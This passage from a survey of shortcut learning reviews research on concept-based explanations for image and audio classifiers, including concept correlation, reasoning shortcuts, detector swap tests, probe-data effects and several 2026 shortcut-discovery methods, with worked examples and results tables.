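Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, looked for this in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. When they edited out a bird's bill, the detectors remained confident about the missing bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these three scores stayed high even when they removed the whole head. In a collection of German traffic signs, the numbers 1 and 2 often appear together. Removing the 2 affected the scores for both numbers, but removing the 1 hardly affected either. The scores varied a good deal between models, so other features of the signs may also have affected them.

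For a more controlled test, Heidemann and colleagues used the CLEVR software to render images with two to four shapes from a set of six. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with triangular facets) appeared together. On test images without this correlation, the torus detector stayed accurate at every correlation level used in training, but the icosphere detector got worse once the training correlation reached about 0.9.

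If two concepts each appear in half of the images and have correlation *r*, the share of images that contain only one of them is

(1 − r) / 2

At r = 0.9, only one of the two shapes is present in 5% of cases, so a detector that looked only for the torus would still be right about the icosphere 95% of the time on similar data. The usual test accuracy did not reveal the problem in Heidemann and colleagues' experiment.

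When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on uncorrelated images was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The network's icosphere output had probably learned to detect the torus, which would explain why its accuracy was below 50%. A torus detector is right about the icosphere only when both shapes are present or both are absent. That happens in 44% of images if the shapes in each image are all different and images with two, three and four shapes are equally common.

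The damage can also spread to concepts outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy fell to 45.1% on cubes and 80.7% on cylinders. Cubes and cylinders look somewhat alike, and Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the network failed to learn features needed to detect both. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 18.3 points but did not improve it on cubes. Another drawback is that CUB would need 112 networks, one for each attribute that researchers usually use.

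Giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two concepts works better for the correlated pair itself. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. But the method needs such images, and the researchers tested it with only one correlated pair at a time. In the traffic-sign data, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images of each kind even to compare the detectors' accuracy.

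### Reasoning shortcuts

Some neuro-symbolic models learn their concepts without concept labels. The developers supply a rule that connects the concepts to the class, and training adjusts the concept detectors until the rule produces the right answers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study what they call reasoning shortcuts, where the model gets the right answers using concepts that do not mean what the developers intended.

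Their example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In a simplified version with only these two concepts, the following assignments both satisfy the rule in every possible scene:

| Scene | Intended concepts | Unintended concepts | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | None | None | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
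| Red light and pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian | Red light | Stop |

A car whose detectors use the unintended concepts drives correctly. But if developers reuse those detectors in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues count the assignments that fit a task with the formula

N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data}

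where *g* is the true set of concepts in a scene, α turns it into the set that the model detects, and β is the rule. The expression in braces counts 1 if the assignment α gives the right action in every scene and 0 otherwise. In the example, a clear road has only one acceptable encoding, while each of the other three scenes can have any of the three encodings that lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are unintended. More data would not reduce this number, because the four scenes already cover every combination.

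The remedies work by ruling out assignments. If the model also has to learn the ambulance's rule, only 4 of the 27 remain, but this requires a second task that uses the same concepts. If one detector can react only to the traffic light and the other only to pedestrians, only the intended assignment remains. This restriction is easy to enforce when the objects are already separate, but hard otherwise. Labelling the concepts in all four scenes would also leave only the intended assignment.

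Separate detectors are not enough to prevent shortcuts when the training data lack some combinations of concepts. In one of Marconato and colleagues' experiments, models had to add two handwritten digits, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. One model had an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums but 0.2% for the digits. No single remedy worked for all three types of model they tested. Combinations of remedies that included concept labels raised two of the types above 95% on the digits, while the third reached at most 61.5%.

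On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised the F1 score for the concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered it for the car's actions from 71.4% to 68.2%.

An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns both its concepts and the rule that maps them to labels, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) counts the possibilities for a model that has to tell whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. There are 64 reasoning shortcuts when the correct rule is fixed in advance, and about 100,000 combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules when the model also learns the rule.

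A CBM was trained on this task with all ten digits but without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model could fit these data by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first. The missing pairs would then give −1, a value that never occurs in training. The table shows the F1 scores for the class. Here, examples of the rule are true concept values paired with the correct class.

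| Extra supervision | Pairs like the training data | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels, the detectors learned to identify the digits, but training still did not constrain the classifier to learn the right rule for unseen pairs. Only combining both kinds of supervision worked, and that requires labels for every concept. In Bortolotti and colleagues' tests, three common remedies that need no labels (reconstructing the image, spreading predictions evenly over the concepts, and contrastive learning) did not improve the concepts or the rule, although contrastive learning kept the model from merging different digits into one concept.

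### The swap test

If two independently trained models both use "gray" to mean gray, the classifier from one should work with the detectors from the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a test. They train several CBMs with the same list of concepts, exchange their detectors, and measure the loss:

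swap drop = accuracy with its own detectors − accuracy with another model's detectors

They trained the detectors and the classifier jointly, with the loss

L = L_class + λ · L_concept

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. On CUB, with λ = 1, average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.2%, a drop of about half a point. They then varied λ on simple drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, so random guessing would score about 20%.

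| λ | Accuracy with own detectors (%) | Accuracy after the swap (%) | Agreement with true concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

At the lowest setting, the concepts matched their labels only about half the time, as expected by chance, while classification remained nearly perfect. Each model had apparently learned its own encoding, which other models' classifiers could not use, and the ordinary test score did not show this.

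As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one set of detectors with five classifiers at once and hid a random fifth of the concept scores from each classifier, which made a code that suited only one classifier less useful. At λ = 0.1, accuracy after the swap rose from 26.1% to 48.6%, but at λ = 0.01 it reached only 27.1%. Adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts brought small further gains on the drawings but lowered accuracy on CUB from 71.4% to 69.2%. Giving the concept labels full weight worked far better than either method, but this only helps when good labels are available.

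Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test exposes private codes, but if all the detectors make the same mistake, exchanging them changes nothing. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that detectors trained on concept labels can still learn correlated features, such as a blue background that always accompanies "wings". The CUB results suggest that this limitation matters, because Heidemann and colleagues used the same 112 attributes and the same type of network, and their detectors still detected bill features when the bill was no longer in the picture.

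Detectors that agree on average can still differ on individual images. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five CUB detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and this concept accounted for much of the uncertainty in its prediction.

### A missing or badly chosen vocabulary

Some methods also give concept explanations for ordinary classifiers, which have no concept layer. They run the trained classifier on a probe data set, a separate collection of images with concept labels, and look for concepts that match its outputs or internal activity. These methods can only find labelled concepts. If the labels for the CLEVR-Hans3 CNN covered shape and size but not colour, and the probe images had the same confounder as the training data, the best explanation of class 1 would be "large cube and large cylinder",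 which is the intended rule, even though the CNN required gray.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that concept explanations depend heavily on the probe data, the labelled images used to produce them. They explained the same scene classifier twice with the same method, once using images and labels from ADE20k and once using those from Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". Another method names individual units inside the network, and 60 of the 123 units it labelled got very different names from the two collections. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

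The concepts in an explanation were also often harder to learn than the class they were supposed to explain. The median average precision, corrected for how common each label is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For example, the explanation of "bathroom" listed toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. The classifier therefore probably did not recognise these objects first and infer the room from them, and the explanation may only list what bathrooms usually contain.

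A larger concept vocabulary is more likely to include the confounder, but people find it harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check and 56.8% when they had 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the classifier's answer correctly 64.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60.0% with a few example images instead. Most participants preferred explanations with between 8 and 32 concepts.

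Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, choosing ones that are easier to learn than the classes, and using probe images that resemble the training data. They concede that few collections have the labels needed to follow the last two recommendations. Probe images that resemble the training data are also likely to contain the same confounder, which makes shortcuts harder to find. In confounded images of class 1, "gray" and "large cube" always occur together, so a method that only compares labels with outputs cannot show which one the classifier uses. Clean probe images could separate the two, but developers who have clean images with class labels can measure the validation-test gap directly.

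### Which of these failures could affect the CLEVR-Hans results?

Reasoning shortcuts are unlikely to explain the results of Stammer and colleagues. They trained their detectors on attribute labels before using the class labels, so training did not reward changing the meaning of "gray" to fit a class. Shindo and colleagues likewise trained their system's concepts for left, right and front on examples labelled for each concept. By contrast, Bortolotti and colleagues trained models without concept labels on another three-class version of CLEVR. These models had F1 scores of 0.99 for the class but only 0.19 to 0.25 for the concepts, and even the model that had the correct rule from the start reached only 0.25 for the concepts.

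Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a classifier can use either of two strongly correlated concepts, even with perfect detectors. The gray cube is a shortcut of this kind. Marconato and colleagues also distinguish it from reasoning shortcuts, because it occurs with high-quality concepts.

Correlated concepts are also unlikely to be a problem, because Stammer and colleagues trained the detectors on ordinary CLEVR scenes, where cubes come in every colour. The vocabulary covers both planted confounders, gray and metal, with an entry for each in the table. Few real data sets offer either uncorrelated concepts for training the detectors or a vocabulary that covers the confounders.

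Leakage is harder to exclude, because training the detectors separately does not prevent it. The neuro-symbolic model rounds its scores for shape, size and colour, which prevents the most obvious form of leakage, but the positions and apparently the material scores remain continuous. The detector might give a gray rubber cube a slightly higher "metal" score than a yellow one, so that the score would contain some information about colour. The uncorrected classifier would gain little from this information, since it can use "gray" directly. But a classifier that is not allowed to use "gray" could use the "metal" score instead, and the explanations would then make the correction look more successful than it was.

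Stammer and colleagues' test with the true table of objects cannot separate the effect of recognition mistakes from that of any leakage, because the true values remove both. A better test would be to round the material scores as well, retrain the corrected model, and check whether its accuracy on clean images changes.

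## Can concepts reveal an unknown shortcut in real images and sound?

In the CLEVR-Hans experiments, the concepts had names and the researchers knew the confounder. Developers more often have an ordinary trained network with thousands of unnamed internal values, and they don't know which shortcut to look for.

Three image collections are common test cases for this situation. In Waterbirds, the confounder is the background, which the makers added by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the confounder is gender. In the ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs, many benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign" and miss a melanoma that has one.

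### Why finding a concept is not enough

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a linear probe, but the network may not use the information the probe finds, as Singh argued for language models. If the last layer computes s = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂, a probe on its inputs can recover x₂ perfectly, even though changing x₂ never changes a prediction.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement demonstrate the difference in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They ran automatic concept discovery on a network that had learned a shortcut and isolated visual patterns that predicted the class. When the data changed, the patterns stopped predicting it. The same patterns were still distinct in a network trained without the shortcut, where they predicted the class again once the researchers restored the biased data. Finding such a pattern therefore does not show which of the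 two networks learned the shortcut.

A probe can even appear to find a concept that is missing from the network. Suppose a layer contains only a perfect score for melanoma, and half of the images used to test the probe show melanomas. If 90% of the melanomas and none of the other images have a dark microscope frame, a probe that predicts a frame for every melanoma and for no other image will be right 95% of the time.

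Another common tool is the concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activity that is supposed to represent a concept. Researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that these weights also respond to unrelated signals. For example, take two units with the values

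unit 1 = c + d

unit 2 = d

where *c* is 1 if the image shows a band-aid and *d* depends on the lighting. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives *c* exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). But adding a band-aid changes the activity by (1, 0). If the network's output is −1 times unit 2, a band-aid has no effect on it, yet moving along (1, −1) raises the output. A test that used this direction would wrongly report that the network relies on band-aids.

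Pahde and colleagues instead use the difference between the average activity on examples with the concept and on examples without it. This gives the correct direction, (1, 0), if the lighting is the same on average in both groups. If band-aids mostly appear in bright photographs, the difference also includes the lighting.

### Testing reliance by intervention

A more direct test is to change the concept, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes. Pasting the source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari was a test of this kind. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do something similar inside the network. They run it on an image and on a copy without the suspected cue, such as a Waterbirds picture with the background removed or replaced. At one layer, they replace the original activity at the cue's position with the activity from the copy, and then let the network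 finish. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

W = (z − z_swap) / (z − z_removed)

where *z* is the class score for the original image, z_swap is the score after the replacement and z_removed is the score for the copy. If the three scores are 4.0, 1.6 and 1.0, W is 0.8, so the swap removes 80% of the effect.

In tests on Waterbirds and UrbanCars with two types of network, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By that depth, information about the cue had spread to other positions. A swap in a late layer can therefore have little effect even when the network relies heavily on the cue, so a negative result there is weak evidence that the network ignores it. The method also needs a mask that marks the cue, so someone must already suspect it.

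### Scoring many concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address the problem of correlated concepts by scoring all the candidates at once. Their method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activity each concept explains:

1. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most strongly, then repeat on what remains.
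2. Within each combination, start with the concept that has the largest weight and record how much variation it explains.
3. Give every further concept credit only for what it adds.

The class label competes with the concepts for credit, and whatever nothing on the list explains appears as an unexplained share.

Suppose one direction of activity has a correlation of 0.8 with a patient's sex. Income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex and is related to the activity only through sex, so its correlation with the activity is 0.4. Scored separately, sex explains 64% of the variation in the activity and income explains 16%. ICON attributes 64% to sex and none to income, and reports the other 36% as unexplained.

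Rane and colleagues tested this on skin-lesion classifiers by adding a microscope frame to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images used for training. As the frame became more common, its share of the concept scores at the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also tested the network trained without frames on images in which frames and melanoma went together. ICON gave the frame less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from all the training images, ICON again gave less than 1%, while the difference-of-averages method of Pahde and colleagues gave about 9%.

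Giving all the shared credit to the strongest candidate prevents false alarms, but it could hide a shortcut. If nearly every melanoma has a frame, the class label can receive the credit that belongs to the frame. In the test that detected the frame, only 10% of the melanomas used for the check had one, so the data contained plenty of counterexamples. The tests with strong correlations were designed to find false alarms, so they do not show whether ICON would still detect a learned shortcut under those conditions.

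Rane and colleagues also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 30 concepts they supplied, sex explained the most variation in the output. When they retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the result supports ICON's finding of a shortcut that nobody had planted.

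For a network that estimates age from brain scans, ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the output to age and left 22% unexplained. The researchers also tracked this network during training, which few studies of concepts have done. In the early epochs, ICON explained little of the variation and attributed most of that to the position of the scanner, but age replaced it as training continued. A check at that stage would have flagged a problem that largely disappeared without intervention.

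An unexplained share can mean that the list lacks an important concept, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method misses. ICON cannot distinguish between these cases or identify the missing concept. *Hide and Seek* gives related evidence that an unlisted shortcut has measurable effects. As its coloured block became more common in training, attributions to real concepts and clean accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. But this comparison requires a series of models, which a developer with a single network does not have.

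### Learning from the network's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for shortcuts without a list of concepts. Their method needs a trained network and a separate set of images with class labels. For each class, it has four steps:

1. Cut patches from the images that the network assigns to the class.
2. Split the network's activity on these patches into about ten recurring patterns, which serve as concepts. The activity is approximated as a sum of the patterns, with no negative amounts.
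3. For each misclassified image, compute how the activity would have to change to correct the mistake.
4. Record which concepts this change would add or remove.

The reasoning is that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird still looks like a waterbird, so the network probably missed the water. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird was probably in front of water. A concept's score is

S = ½ (E_missed + E_wrong)

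where E_missed is the increase in the share of missed images that have the concept, and E_wrong is the decrease in its share among images wrongly assigned to the class.

Suppose the network misses 100 waterbirds, and the correction raises the number with the concept "sea" from 10 to 80. Among 50 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it lowers the number with "sea" from 45 to 10. Both shares change by 0.70, so S is 0.70. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept with a score above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with the known confounders.

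On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and confounders. An automatic labelling program described them with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA, the flagged concepts correlated with gender only slightly more than the others, at 0.16 compared with 0.12. The top labels for one of the "blond" concepts were "human hair" and "hair". Vitry and colleagues think this concept may reflect the length or shape of the hair, but a person who read only the labels would probably accept it as legitimate evidence of blond hair.

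The researchers then removed the flagged concepts from the network's activity without retraining the network. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows worst-group accuracy over ten runs.

| Data set | Original network (%) | Flagged concepts removed (%) | Random concepts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
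| Coloured digits, concepts from confounded images | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Coloured digits, concepts from clean images | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

The improvement on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network relied on the flagged concepts. On CelebA, the random-removal control varied so much between runs that the comparison is less certain. Removing the flagged concepts made the coloured-digit networks worse, possibly because those concepts also carried information about the digits' shapes.

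The method also flagged between one and two concepts, on average, in networks trained on digits whose colours were random. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered accuracy, so a flag does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. The method can also miss shortcuts. In the networks trained on confounded digits, it never flagged a concept for the nines, whose usual colour was grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the networks treated grey as a default and did not encode it strongly.

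Like the detectors that look for hard training examples, this method depends on counterexamples, and it would have almost none to use in the confounded images of CLEVR-Hans3.

### Describing skin-lesion photographs in words

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) train a vision-language model, which writes text about images, to produce more distinctive descriptions. The model writes 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how well each one fits that image compared with the other images in a batch of 1,300. "A photograph of skin" would score poorly because it fits every skin-lesion photograph equally well. The researchers then train the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions. This part of the method uses no class or concept labels.

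The model was trained on pictures of plants and animals, then applied to 29,967 skin-lesion photographs. Its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had been given no information about the calibration patches. A developer who read these descriptions might well investigate why so many benign lesions had patches next to them.

However, the experiment did not test whether a developer would notice the shortcut. Xiang and colleagues used existing labels showing which photographs had patches to find the ten concept clusters that best identified those photographs. They then flagged 6,463 training images that matched these clusters. Of these, 95.5% had patches, and they included 83.4% of all the images with patches. The model thus produced suitable concepts without labels, but choosing among them required knowing about the shortcut.

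The researchers removed the flagged images and retrained a linear classifier that uses the concepts. They then added patches to malignant test images that the classifier had recognised correctly. The patches caused it to misclassify 74.9% of these images as benign before the removal and 59.9% afterwards.

Some of the remaining errors may come from images that the flags missed. The reported figures imply that about 7,400 training images had patches, so roughly 1,200 benign images with patches stayed in the training set. Removing images also doesn't add melanomas with patches, which would have taught the classifier that a patch does not rule out cancer. A classifier trained without any patches would show how many errors come simply from pasting an unfamiliar object into the picture.

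Ten volunteers preferred the trained model's descriptions to the original model's in 96% of comparisons. But their instructions were to treat any information about the background as low quality. Many confounders are in the background, so this result is weak evidence of whether the descriptions would help people find a shortcut.

### Naming shortcuts in sound

A sound classifier can take shortcuts too, for example by recognising applause from the laughter that often comes with it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, look for such shortcuts using only a classifier's inputs and outputs:

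1. Mask different parts of a recording to find out which tenths of a second affect the prediction most.
2. Keep the most important 10% and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model reduce the descriptions of 30 recordings to five concepts for each audio model.
5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six audio models support.

The researchers chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the second sound always accompanied the first, and another on recordings without the second sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent. The table gives the first classifier's average recall on the target sound and on all other sounds combined.

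| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with accompanying sound (%) | Recall without it (%) | Concept found for the accompanying sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car and male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | None |

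The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers learned. For the fourth, wind, it produced "Continuous Sound", which is too vague, although someone could identify the wind by listening to the recordings. One of the six audio models produced the expected concept in every case, so the voting rule seems to have kept the method from giving a correct answer for the wind.

No concept related to the accompanying sound appeared for the dog classifier or for any of the five classifiers trained without that sound, so in that sense there were no false alarms. The dog result also suggests that the method does more than list every sound in a recording, since the recordings contained clocks but no related concept appeared. A stronger test would be to run the clean applause classifier on recordings with laughter and check whether "laughter" appears among the concepts.

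A developer who did not know about the planted sounds would still have had some odd results to investigate. The concepts for the clean applause classifier were "Beep", "Applause", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" to the audio models misidentifying applause, and "Beep" to music cut into short fragments. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause recordings had crowd-related labels. Testing this would require recordings of applause without a crowd.

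### How much was known in advance

The methods need different kinds of help, and their developers count different things as a detection.

| Method | What it needs | What counts as a detection | Origin of the shortcuts tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rane and colleagues | Labels for classes and all candidate concepts, and the network's activity | A concept explains a large share of the output | One added by the researchers, one not planted |
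| Vitry and colleagues | Class labels, mistakes, the network's activity and gradients, and someone to interpret the concepts | A score above 0.55, checked against known confounders | Three known benchmarks |
| Xiang and colleagues | A vision-language model, CLIP, and patch labels to select concepts | Flagged images have patches | One known from earlier research |
| Bolaños and colleagues | Six audio-language models, a language model, and someone to review the concepts | A concept matches the accompanying sound | Four arranged by the researchers |

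These experiments cover ten learned shortcuts. The researchers planted or arranged six: the microscope frame, the digit colours and the four sounds. Earlier researchers had built a seventh, the Waterbirds backgrounds. The other three were not planted, but the skin-lesion patches and the link between gender and blond hair were already well known, and Vitry and colleagues had strengthened the hair link by selecting images. Only the binge-drinking network's reliance on sex was new, and ICON could find it because sex was on the list of 30 concepts.

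The four sets of experiments either compare a method's output with an answer the researchers already had or check a suspected concept afterwards. A more realistic test would give developers a mix of networks, some with shortcuts they didn't know about and some with none, and have them decide which networks to distrust and what the shortcuts were.

Some shortcuts may also have no name that a person would recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses this problem in medical images, where people may be unable to see the relevant feature. Its method, OSCAR, ranks image regions by their importance to three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. Comparing the rankings can show where a shortcut is without naming it, but someone still has to choose and label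 the sensitive attribute.
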